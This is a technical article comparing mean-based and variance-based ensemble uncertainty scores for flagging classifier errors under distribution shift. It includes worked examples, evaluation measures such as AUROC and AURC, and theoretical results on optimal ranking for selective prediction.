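# Ensemble disagreement as an uncertainty score under distribution shift: how mean and variance statistics compare

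## Which predictions should an uncertainty score flag, and how is success measured?

An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, trained for the same task. Their predictions for a given input are usually close together but sometimes far apart. An uncertainty score condenses these predictions into one number, which should be high when the ensemble's answer is likely to be wrong. Mean scores use only the members' average prediction, while the variance score is the variance of the probabilities they predict. The choice between them matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Errors usually become more common then, and labels for counting them are rarely available.

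People use uncertainty scores to decide how to handle individual predictions. A hospital might send the most uncertain X-rays to a radiologist and let the software handle the rest. This is an example of selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer for the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores.

### Predicted probabilities and ensembles

A classifier computes one number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into predicted probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes, a single probability is enough, and the classifier predicts "positive" when it exceeds a threshold. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that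 predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Softmax doesn't guarantee this, and a classifier that is calibrated on its developers' test data can be poorly calibrated on other data.

A standard deep ensemble consists of several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, put the usual number at five, with diminishing returns after that. Many different networks fit the same training data about equally well, and different starting weights tend to lead to different ones. The members therefore agree where the training data constrain them and can differ elsewhere. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as a single network.

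Another way to make members differ is to train each on its own random resample of the training data. A single network can also stand in for many through dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on every pass. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different prediction each time. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the resulting members stay close to one solution and tend to understate uncertainty far from the training data. They report a worse case in BatchEnsemble, an efficient design whose members share most of their weights and come out nearly identical.

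A last option, test-time augmentation, uses one classifier and compares its predictions on altered copies of the input, such as shifted or flipped versions of an image. Disagreement here measures how sensitive one network is to small changes in the input, rather than how much separately trained networks disagree.

### Kinds of shift, and why confidence survives them

Corruption, which adds blur, noise or artificial fog to the same photographs, is the easiest shift to produce. A new source of data is harder to imitate. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on images from one American hospital and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Another shift introduces unseen subgroups of a known class, such as a dog breed absent from the training photographs. In all these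 cases the classifier can still give a correct answer, but it can't when the class itself is new. For example, a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about an airplane.

Most benchmarks rely on artificial corruption because it is easy to produce and its severity can be adjusted in steps. This reliance is a weakness. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) cites earlier work that found little or no correlation between natural and synthetic shifts, and for that reason introduces a traffic dataset with different camera setups, real bad weather and unusual objects.

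Classifiers often remain confident on inputs unlike their training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that training rewards a network only for features that separate the classes it has. If an airplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats, a network trained on those two classes will confidently label it a dog, because softmax has no "neither" class to assign probability to. They tested 14 image models with a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, and on average over 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

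Extrapolation adds to the problem. In a two-class model the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z grows in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary. The probability is 0.88 at z = 2, 0.98 at z = 4 and 0.9997 at z = 8. An input far from the boundary can therefore get a near-certain prediction even where there were no training data. Ensemble members may extrapolate in different directions, in which case their average probability moves back towards 0.5 and their spread grows.

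*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) did the most to establish ensembles under distribution shift, and later work still relies on it. The study applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities to standard image collections, and also tested text, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under shift on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. One measure was the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For a quarter of the corrupted test sets, this gap was at least 0.288 with a single network, compared with 0.110 with the ensemble. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce the gain.

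There were exceptions. A Bayesian method did best on handwritten digits, and dropout overtook ensembles on one measure once the advertising data were heavily scrambled. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the ensemble's lead narrows when each member is properly calibrated to begin with. The benchmark is of little use for comparing mean and variance, because its confidence and entropy figures all come from the averaged prediction. It shows that averaging several networks helps, without testing whether their disagreement adds anything.

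### Errors and unfamiliar inputs are different targets

Error detection means ranking inputs so that misclassified ones come first. Novelty detection, which most papers call out-of-distribution detection, means ranking them so that inputs from outside the training distribution come first. It is easy to slide from one to the other, since shifted inputs do produce more errors. Some invented counts for 1,000 inputs make the gap visible:

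| | Classified correctly | Misclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Shifted | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A score that ranks every shifted input above every familiar one, and is otherwise random, is a perfect novelty detector. But a user who flags the top 200 inputs to find errors will flag 140 correct predictions and miss 40 errors. A perfect error detector, in turn, misses many shifted inputs, because its first 100 flags include only 60 of the 200.

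Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, based their argument on this difference. Nearly all these scores have the stated purpose of catching a classifier's mistakes, so they argued that a score should be tested on whether it flags wrong predictions, whatever the cause of the error. If a test counts every shifted input as a target, a score does worse for assigning high confidence to a correct answer on a blurred photograph, even though a user would want that confidence. They also called for testing every family of scores together, on every type of shift. When they did so, the largest class probability performed best overall, ahead of many methods that were more complex.

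Later results fit the argument. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, once in the ordinary way and once on images patched together from two photographs. The ordinary version was better at ranking its own errors, while the version trained on patched images was better at picking out handwritten digits, which belong to none of the classes. In *MOOD* (2026), which concerns predicting material properties, detectors did little better than chance at spotting shifted inputs. Yet for each detector, in the median setting, withholding its highest-ranked inputs reduced prediction error more than withholding inputs at random.

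A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give. Li, Lu and colleagues found that uncertainty scores distinguished these pictures from pictures of unseen classes only slightly better than chance.

Novelty detection is still useful. An engineer may want to know that the data have changed even if accuracy holds, and every prediction on a new class is wrong, so flagging those inputs also flags errors. Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that a system should use two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. That seems sensible in practice, but it makes it more important to say whether a given score was good at detecting novelty, errors or both.

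### Measuring a ranking

To illustrate the measures, suppose a classifier labels ten machine recordings "fault" or "no fault". This example uses a mean score, one minus the largest average probability, but any other uncertainty score would also work. All the values are invented.

| Rank, least uncertain first | Score | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | no fault | correct |
| 2 | 0.04 | fault | correct |
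| 3 | 0.07 | no fault | correct |
| 4 | 0.11 | fault | wrong |
| 5 | 0.16 | no fault | correct |
| 6 | 0.22 | fault | correct |
| 7 | 0.28 | no fault | correct |
| 8 | 0.35 | no fault | wrong |
| 9 | 0.41 | no fault | correct |
| 10 | 0.47 | no fault | wrong |

**AUROC** is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen target above a randomly chosen other input. Ties count as one half, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states, and chance level is 0.5. Here the targets are the three errors, and pairing each with the seven correct predictions gives 21 pairs. The error at rank 10 is above all seven correct predictions, the one at rank 8 is above six, and the one at rank 4 is above three. The error therefore ranks higher in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

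An AUROC can be interpreted only when the target is known. On the 1,000 inputs of the earlier table, a perfect novelty detector has an AUROC of 1 for novelty and 0.72 for errors. A perfect error detector that is otherwise random has an AUROC of 0.63 for novelty. Real values for errors are often modest. Chapagai and colleagues used distance from the decision threshold to identify false findings among those their classifiers reported as present, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.69 across hospitals and models.

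**The false positive rate at 95% detection** is the share of non-targets flagged when the cut-off is set to catch 95% of the targets. With only three errors, all three must be caught, which requires lowering the cut-off to 0.11. This also flags four of the seven correct predictions, a rate of 0.57. The measure depends heavily on the few targets that are hardest to catch. Conventions also vary. Li, Lu and colleagues set the cut-off to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then count the unfamiliar inputs that are also accepted.

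**The share of flagged negatives that are false negatives** suits tasks in which a missed case is the most serious mistake. For example, if the user flags the five most uncertain recordings, and the classifier answered "no fault" for four of them but was wrong about two, the share is 2/4, or 0.50. Among all seven "no fault" answers, the share is 2/7, or 0.29. This overall share has to be reported too, because distribution shift alone can raise it a great deal. At Stanford, one of the X-ray classifiers caught about 1 of 121 cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) among 720 images, so at least one in six of its negative answers was a miss even before any were flagged.

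**The risk-coverage curve** describes selective prediction. Coverage is the share of predictions the user keeps, starting from the least uncertain, and risk is the error rate among them. Keeping five of the ten recordings gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 0.20, compared with 0.30 for all ten. Chapagai and colleagues report that 56.6% of their convolutional network's findings in Hanoi were false. Keeping only the half furthest from the decision threshold reduces this to 42.1%.

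**AURC**, the area under that curve, averages the risk over all coverages, so lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses a simple version that computes the error rate among the first one, first two, and so on up to all N predictions, then takes the mean of the N results. For the ten recordings, this gives 0.153. Many papers report AURC multiplied by 1,000, which here would be 153.

Jaeger and colleagues found that older code gave each input with a tied score its own step on the curve, so the result depended partly on the arbitrary order of those inputs. *ShiftGuard* instead averages over the possible orders. Disagreement scores are especially prone to this problem because they cluster near zero wherever confident members agree.

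### Why AURC also depends on accuracy

A random ordering leaves the expected error rate the same at every coverage, so its expected AURC equals the classifier's error rate, which is 0.30 for the ten recordings. With a random score, a classifier that errs on 10% of inputs has an expected AURC of 0.10, which is better than the 0.153 above even though the ranking is worthless. Even a perfect ranking of the ten recordings has an AURC of 0.065, because all three errors must be included by the time coverage reaches 100%.

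Jaeger and colleagues consider it an advantage that AURC reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the score's ranking of its predictions. A user wants few unnoticed errors and doesn't much care whether a better classifier prevented them or a better score caught them. Some scores also require a change in training that can make the classifier less accurate, which AUROC alone would not show. When mean and variance scores are computed from the same ensemble, with the same final predictions, the accuracy is the same, so any difference in AURC comes from the ranking. Between different ensembles, the difference can also come from accuracy.

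AURC has a further peculiarity. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that it puts excessive weight on the most confident errors. Swap the outcomes at ranks 1 and 4 in the table, and AURC jumps from 0.153 to 0.337. That is worse than random ordering, even though AUROC, at 0.62, is still above chance. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the errors kept by all inputs instead of by the inputs kept. With accuracy a, it equals

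(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

For the ten recordings this gives 0.095, and 0.125 after the swap, against 0.15 for a random score. In published rankings, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking because of a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Such errors could also cause a small AURC gap between a mean score and a variance score, so reporting several measures is useful. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports AURC, AUROC, the false positive rate at 95% detection and accuracy.

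## How do mean and variance statistics turn several predictions into one score?

In a two-class ensemble of K members, each member assigns a probability p to the positive class. The ensemble outputs the average of these probabilities, m, and compares it with the decision threshold, τ.

Choosing the more probable class is the same as setting the threshold τ at 0.5 (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020, *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis*). Screening systems often need a different value because a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. In *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (2020), which covers machine faults and eye disease, Jin, Tan and colleagues set τ where false alarms on development data reached a preset rate.

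The formulas below assume the ensemble averages probabilities. Some ensembles instead average the members' raw outputs before the softmax, which changes the confidence, as Gillis and Trappenberg note.

### Scores computed from the average

The most direct mean score measures how close the average is to the threshold. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, write it as

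1 − |m − τ|

so that it reaches its maximum of 1 when the average lies exactly on the threshold. A second mean score is one minus the largest average probability, which for two classes is the smaller of m and 1 − m. A third is the entropy of the average,

−m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)

which, with logarithms to base 2, runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit at m = 0.5.

At a threshold of 0.5, these three scores rank inputs identically because each depends only on how far m is from 0.5. At other thresholds, their rankings can differ. If τ is 0.2, an average of 0.22 has a distance score of 0.98, while an average of 0.5 scores 0.70. Entropy reverses that order because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Tan and colleagues suggest using entropy when nobody has chosen a threshold yet.

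### Scores computed from the spread

The variance score is the average squared distance of the members from their mean:

v = average of (p − m)²

Many authors divide the sum of squares by K − 1 instead of K, which gives the sample variance s² = v × K/(K − 1). For a fixed ensemble size, both variances and their square roots, the standard deviations, rank inputs identically.

The variance formula printed both by Tan and colleagues and in *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* lacks the square on the deviations. Without it, the positive and negative deviations cancel and every input scores exactly zero. This must be a misprint, since the text describes a sample variance and the reported scores differ between inputs.

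Another disagreement score uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Averaging the members' divergences from the ensemble's prediction gives

average of [p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m))]

The same two papers also give this formula incompletely, leaving out the division by K and the term for the negative class. The full average divergence from the mean equals the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

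The simplest disagreement score converts each member's probability to a yes or no vote and takes the share of votes that differ from the ensemble's answer. This discards each member's confidence and produces many ties, since five members usually give only 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Most of the votes can even differ from the ensemble's answer. If three members predict 0.45 and two predict 0.95, the average of 0.65 is positive, although three of the five votes are negative.

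### How the two kinds of score are related

The variance is also the average of p² minus m². A member's own uncertainty can be measured as p(1 − p), which is zero at certainty and reaches 0.25 at p = 0.5. Its average over the members is m minus the average of p². Adding the two cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m², so

m(1 − m) = v + average of p(1 − p)

The left side is the total uncertainty of the ensemble's prediction, and the right side splits it into disagreement and average member uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) derives the same identity from the law of total variance. If we pick a member at random and then draw a 0 or 1 with that member's probability, the outcome has variance m(1 − m), partly because the members' probabilities differ and partly because the draw itself is random.

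m(1 − m) is itself a mean score, and at a threshold of 0.5 it ranks inputs the same way as the other mean scores. The mean and variance scores therefore differ only in the members' own uncertainty, which m(1 − m) includes and v leaves out. If members could output only 0 or 1, as in schemes that count votes, that uncertainty would be zero, v would equal m(1 − m), and the rankings would be the same. The choice between the scores depends on whether uncertainty that the members share is a sign of error.

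Many papers label average member uncertainty "aleatoric" (caused by noise in the data) and disagreement "epistemic" (caused by a lack of knowledge). Those labels don't follow from the algebra, which holds for any K numbers between 0 and 1, however they arose. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modeling convention, because the same variability can fall under either label depending on the chosen model and input features.

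The variance does have one exact interpretation. The Brier score is the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. As Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, explain, the average member's Brier score exceeds the ensemble's by exactly the variance. Take four members at 0.05 and one at 0.95, whose average is 0.23:

| True answer | Average member's squared error | Ensemble's squared error | Difference |
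|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.1825 | 0.0529 | 0.1296 |
| Positive | 0.7225 | 0.5929 | 0.1296 |

For a single input, the variance is the amount by which averaging improves on a typical member. This amount is the same whatever the true answer is, so the variance can be large even when the ensemble is right. To be useful for detecting errors, it must be higher on inputs where the ensemble tends to be wrong, which only experiments can establish.

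### Why large disagreement forces an undecided average

Average member uncertainty can't be negative, so the identity puts a ceiling on the variance:

v ≤ m(1 − m)

If the members' predictions average m, their variance is at most m(1 − m), and it reaches this limit only when every member predicts exactly 0 or 1. A variance of 0.16 therefore requires an average between 0.2 and 0.8, and a variance of 0.20 requires one between about 0.28 and 0.72. Members can't disagree strongly when their average is near 0 or 1, so at a threshold of 0.5, an input with a very high variance score also has a fairly high mean score.

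An average of 0.5 doesn't imply high variance. The variance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, and it is 0 when every member predicts 0.5. The members' average uncertainty and the variance between their predictions add up to at most 0.25, so if the average uncertainty is 0.21, the variance is at most 0.04. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the same point about mutual information, which is high only when members confidently contradict each other.

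When the decision threshold is low, variance is a weaker guide to how close an input is to the threshold. With τ = 0.05, the variance can be at most 0.0475 when the mean prediction m equals the threshold, but about five times as high when m = 0.5. Ranking all decisions by variance would therefore tend to rate inputs well above the threshold as more uncertain than those closest to it.

### Four inputs, two rankings

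Four invented inputs to a five-member ensemble with a threshold of 0.5 show the difference. All members predict 0.50 for the "undecided" input and 0.02 for the "confident" input. For the "split" input, four members predict 0.05 and one predicts 0.95. For the "leaning" input, they predict 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35.

| | Undecided | Split | Leaning | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, m | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
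| Distance score, 1 − \|m − 0.5\| | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| One minus largest average probability | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Entropy of the average, bits | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Variance, v | 0 | 0.1296 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Mutual information, bits | 0 | 0.49 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Share of dissenting votes | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total uncertainty, m(1 − m) | 0.25 | 0.1771 | 0.2100 | 0.0196 |
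| Average member uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.2088 | 0.0196 |

All the mean scores rank the inputs, from most to least uncertain, as undecided, leaning, split and confident. The variance ranks the split input first and the leaning input second, with a much lower score, while the undecided and confident inputs tie at zero. Someone with time to check only two answers would check the undecided and leaning inputs under a mean score, but the split and leaning inputs under the variance.

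The tie is the variance score's most obvious defect. Tan and colleagues illustrate it with five members that all predict 0.5. The decision could hardly be less certain, yet both the variance and the average KL divergence are zero. The mean score has a different defect, because it ranks the split input as less uncertain than the leaning one even though one member is 95% sure that the ensemble's answer is wrong. Whether that member should raise the uncertainty score depends on how often such members turn out to be right.

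If the averages were calibrated, the four negative answers would be wrong 50%, 23%, 30% and 2% of the time, and the mean score would rank them correctly. The variance can improve on that ranking only where the average differs from the true risk, which could realistically happen under distribution shift.

### Reviewing uncertain negatives is the same as lowering the threshold

In the scheme that Tan and colleagues studied, a person already checks every positive decision, and the uncertainty score selects some of the negative ones for an extra look. For a negative decision m is at most τ, so the distance score becomes

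1 − τ + m

Since τ is fixed, this score ranks the negatives by m. Reviewing the highest-ranked negatives and all the positives therefore means reviewing every input whose average exceeds some value t below τ. Lowering the ensemble's threshold to t would send the person the same inputs without an uncertainty score.

In the example, all four decisions are negative. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 selects the undecided and leaning inputs, just as the mean score does. No threshold selects the split input without also selecting the leaning one. The variance score, mutual information and dissenting votes can each do that because they use information that is absent from the ensemble's output.

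Entropy and one minus the largest average probability are also equivalent to a lower threshold here if τ is at most 0.5. When a user ranks positive and negative decisions together, the mean score selects a band on both sides of the threshold, which a single lower threshold can't reproduce. The band still depends only on m.

Tan and colleagues' baseline sends only positive decisions to a person, so any scheme that also sends negatives adds reviews and would catch some missed cases simply because people check more inputs. Jin and colleagues found that lowering the threshold made their ensembles miss fewer mild anomalies but raise more false alarms. A fair test of the variance score therefore compares it with a lower threshold that produces the same number of reviews. Comparing it with the mean score is effectively the same test when both flag equally many negatives.

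### More than two classes

With several classes, each member predicts a list of probabilities that add up to one, and the ensemble averages the lists class by class. One minus the largest average probability and the entropy of the average can both still be used as scores, but they no longer always rank predictions in the same order. Average probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit, and one minus the largest is 0.5. For 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is higher, at 1.37 bits, but one minus the largest is lower, at 0.4. A result for one score based on the mean therefore may not apply to another.

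Variance takes an extra step, because labels such as "cat", "dog" and "airplane" have no numerical order or average. Sale and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, compute the variance of its predicted probability, and add up the results. If V is this sum and Σ adds over classes, the identity becomes

1 − Σm² = V + average of (1 − Σp²)

With two classes, each term is twice its earlier value because the positive and negative probabilities vary by the same amount. V still has a ceiling, which is now 1 − Σm², so if the ensemble gives one class an average probability of 95%, V must be below 0.1. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same split, but with a predicted distribution over class probabilities instead of an ensemble.

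The entropy version has the same form:

entropy of the average = mutual information + average entropy of the members

Abe and colleagues derive this decomposition by writing the entropy of the average prediction m as the mean of −Σ p log m over the members' predictions p. Replacing log m with log(m/p) + log p splits each member's term into its KL divergence from the average and its own entropy.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that both identities belong to one family. If one member, chosen at random, has the true probabilities, total uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting the ensemble's average, and disagreement is the part of that loss that knowing which member was right would remove. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy version and squared loss gives the variance version. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers,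 makes total uncertainty one minus the largest average probability. The choice of loss also matters for selective prediction, where the paper proves which ordering of inputs minimizes the expected loss.

Under zero-one loss, the disagreement term is the average amount by which a member's top probability exceeds the probability it gives the ensemble's answer. Members that choose the ensemble's answer add nothing, however much their probabilities differ, so the term works like a count of dissenting votes weighted by the dissenters' confidence. In the split example, the dissenter gives 0.95 to its own answer and 0.05 to the ensemble's, a gap of 0.90. Averaged over five members, that gap gives a disagreement term of 0.18. Adding the average member uncertainty of 0.05 gives the total of 0.23.

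### Variance and mutual information are close but not identical

When the members of a two-class ensemble differ only slightly, their mutual information, measured with natural logarithms, is roughly the variance divided by 2m(1 − m), where m is the mean predicted probability. The same variance therefore gives higher mutual information when the mean is near 0 or 1. Two members at 0.01 and 0.05 have the same variance as two at 0.48 and 0.52, but about nine times the mutual information. Sale and colleagues consider it an advantage that variance stays the same when all the predictions shift by an equal amount. Someone who cares about relative differences between small probabilities might prefer mutual information because it does change.

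The choice between summed variance and mutual information seems to matter little in practice. Sale and colleagues ran four novelty detection tests with ensembles of five networks, and the AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.013.

Mutual information has drawn criticism because it can stay low when members spread their probabilities widely but in different ways. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative that averages the KL divergence over all pairs of members. This average is more sensitive to such differences, but a single member that gives a class almost no probability can dominate it. For variance, the average squared difference over all pairs, including each member paired with itself, is exactly twice v, so there is no need for a separate pairwise version.

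Mutual information also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members. For an ensemble of five, this limit is 2.3 bits, while the entropy of a prediction over 1,000 classes can reach almost 10 bits. When the entropy of the ensemble's prediction is very high, most of it must therefore come from the members' own uncertainty.

### How noisy is a variance from five or ten members?

For the members at hand, m and v are exact. They become estimates when the question is how a newly trained ensemble of the same kind would score the input, and a spread is harder to estimate from a few numbers than an average. Tan and colleagues' supplement gives the variance of a sample variance, to leading order, as

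(μ₄ − σ⁴) / K

Here σ² is the true variance of member predictions and μ₄ is the average fourth power of their distance from the true mean. If predictions follow a bell curve, the exact typical error of s², relative to the true variance, is the square root of 2/(K − 1):

| Members | Typical error of s² | Range containing 95% of estimates, as a multiple of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 |
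| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.1 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.64 to 1.4 |

The members' predictions for the leaning input have a sample standard deviation of 0.038, so a new ensemble of five would typically have an average within about 0.02 of 0.30. But its variance could easily be half or twice as large. Such errors in the variance would scramble the order of inputs with similar variances, though they would rarely hide a difference as large as the hundredfold gap between the leaning and split inputs.

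Variance is harder to estimate when only an occasional member disagrees, because the predictions no longer resemble a bell curve. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of predicting 0.95 and otherwise predicts 0.05. The true variance is 0.073. Five members all predict the lower value 59% of the time, which gives a variance of zero. If exactly one predicts 0.95, s² is 0.162, more than twice the true value. Even ten members all predict the lower value 35% of the time. The average is also unreliable, rising from 0.05 to 0.23 when one of five members predicts 0.95, so the variance score has no special disadvantage here.

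Tan and colleagues used five or ten separately trained networks, but up to 50 passes for dropout and test-time augmentation, where another prediction takes little computation. Extra passes make the variance estimate more precise without changing what it measures. Tan and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement between dropout passes came from the randomness of dropout rather than from uncertainty about the image, and more passes would not remove that part.

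## What does theory say about which statistic ranks errors best?

Two theoretical arguments favor mean scores. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier derive the chance of error implied by the ensemble's predictions and find that it depends only on their average. Tan, Jin and colleagues argue that sampling noise makes a small ensemble's estimate of its spread too poor to rank inputs well. Both conclusions hold under the stated assumptions, which distribution shift can break.

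### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a loss to a predicted probability once the outcome is known. Hofman and colleagues use the standard definition, in which a rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their true beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

If a forecaster believes that a positive outcome has a 70% chance, the expected loss under the Brier score is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9, so the honest report is better. The absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome is not a proper score because it rewards exaggeration. Its expected value is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

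Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. If the true label has a 70% chance of being positive, any reported probability above 0.5 leads to the answer "positive" and the same 30% chance of being wrong. Counting errors therefore doesn't measure how well-judged the confidence in a single answer is. Confidence starts to matter when someone uses it to decide which answers to keep.

### Why the safest predictions should come first

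Suppose a user ranks n predictions and keeps them from the top down. Let c₁ be the expected loss of the prediction in position 1, c₂ that of the next, and so on. AURC is the mean of n running averages, and the prediction in position j enters all of them from the j-th onward, so its total weight is

w = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

and the expected AURC is the sum of all the products w × c, divided by n.

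The weights fall from the first position to the last. If a riskier prediction stands ahead of a safer one, swapping them moves the larger loss to the smaller weight and lowers the total. Only an ordering from lowest to highest expected loss leaves no such swap to make, so that ordering is the best. Hofman and colleagues prove this for any proper scoring rule. (Their formula for the area lists the most uncertain predictions first, but the proof requires the opposite order, so this looks like a slip.)

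With four predictions the weights are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the first position counts over eight times as much as the last. The result doesn't depend on these particular weights, because putting the safest predictions first minimizes the expected number of errors at every coverage. The same order is therefore also best for AUGRC.

### Why the best score depends only on the average

The proof requires each prediction's expected loss, which nobody knows. Hofman and colleagues replace it with the ensemble's total uncertainty, which treats a randomly chosen member as having the true probabilities. If the ensemble answers a, a given member puts the chance of error at one minus its own probability for a. Averaging over the members gives one minus the average probability of a, which is the largest average probability because the ensemble chose a. The best score for error counting is therefore

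1 − largest average probability

The formula no longer has a term for disagreement among the members, but a dissenting member still affects the result. In the earlier "split" example, the expected chance of error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23, so the dissenter already has a fifth of the weight. Adding a variance score is useful only if the dissenter should have a different weight.

The same is true of logarithmic loss and the Brier score, because the expected loss always weights each outcome by its average probability. The best scores are again mean scores: the entropy of the average for logarithmic loss, and 1 − Σm² for the Brier score.

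The best ranking still doesn't depend on the variance when the two kinds of error are unequally bad. If a missed case counts as a loss of 19 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 19m for a negative answer and 1 − m for a positive one, so the threshold should be 0.05. Negative answers are best ranked by m. But distance from the threshold no longer correctly ranks positive and negative answers together. Averages of 0.03 and 0.07 are equally far from 0.05, but their expected losses are 0.57 and 0.93.

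The principle dates back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Chow's rule is to withhold an answer when the risk of the best available one exceeds the penalty for withholding. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) draws the same conclusion for error counting, that the best score is the probability of error and not an entropy or a divergence.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives the result differently, by treating "this prediction is correct" and "this prediction is wrong" as competing hypotheses. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is then how common such an input is among correct predictions divided by how common it is among wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, this ratio rises with the probability that the prediction is correct. Ranking by the largest predicted probability is therefore optimal if, for every input, that probability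 equals the true chance of being correct.

### Tests on data without a shift

Hofman and colleagues tested the idea on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. One had 20 trees, each at most five levels deep, and predicted forest cover from map data in the Covertype dataset. Another, with trees up to 20 levels deep, classified card hands in the Poker Hand dataset. For each model, they ranked 10,000 test inputs by several scores and measured the area under the curve of errors among the predictions kept. They averaged the results over three runs, and a smaller area is better.

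| Score used for ranking | Covertype | Poker Hand |
|---|---|---|
| One minus largest average probability | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| 1 − Σm² | 0.217 | 0.159 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Dissent weighted by confidence | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Variance, summed over classes | 0.266 | 0.228 |
| Mutual information | 0.276 | 0.224 |

The predicted score came first on both datasets. On Covertype it led the variance by 0.062, with standard deviations across runs of 0.004 and 0.005. The Poker Hand runs varied more, with standard deviations of 0.015 for the mean scores and up to 0.027 for the disagreement scores. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain there, but the gap between the mean scores and the variance is still large. Average member uncertainty used alone also did worse than the best mean score, with 0.225 at best on Covertype and 0.233 on Poker Hand.

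The disagreement score that ignores differences between members who choose the same answer performed best. This fits the theory, since those differences don't change any member's answer. On Covertype, this score even did as well as the entropy of the average prediction.

Hofman and colleagues also claim that the score should match the exact loss by which the user judges the retained predictions, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they measured logarithmic loss on Covertype, the matching score had an area of 0.916 and the Brier-based score 0.915, with standard deviations of about 0.02. Every disagreement score did worse, with an area above 1.04. Using a mean score rather than a disagreement score mattered more than matching the score to the loss, except when predictions were judged by the number of errors.

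These experiments use random splits of the same data, so they support the argument under favorable conditions, where the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. The argument does not cover novelty detection, for which the same paper found mutual information better than the variance.

### What the ensemble's beliefs must get right

The optimal ordering uses true expected losses, but the formula uses the ensemble's estimates of them. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates make the ranking less accurate. Some inaccuracies don't harm the ranking, but others do, even when the ensemble looks well calibrated.

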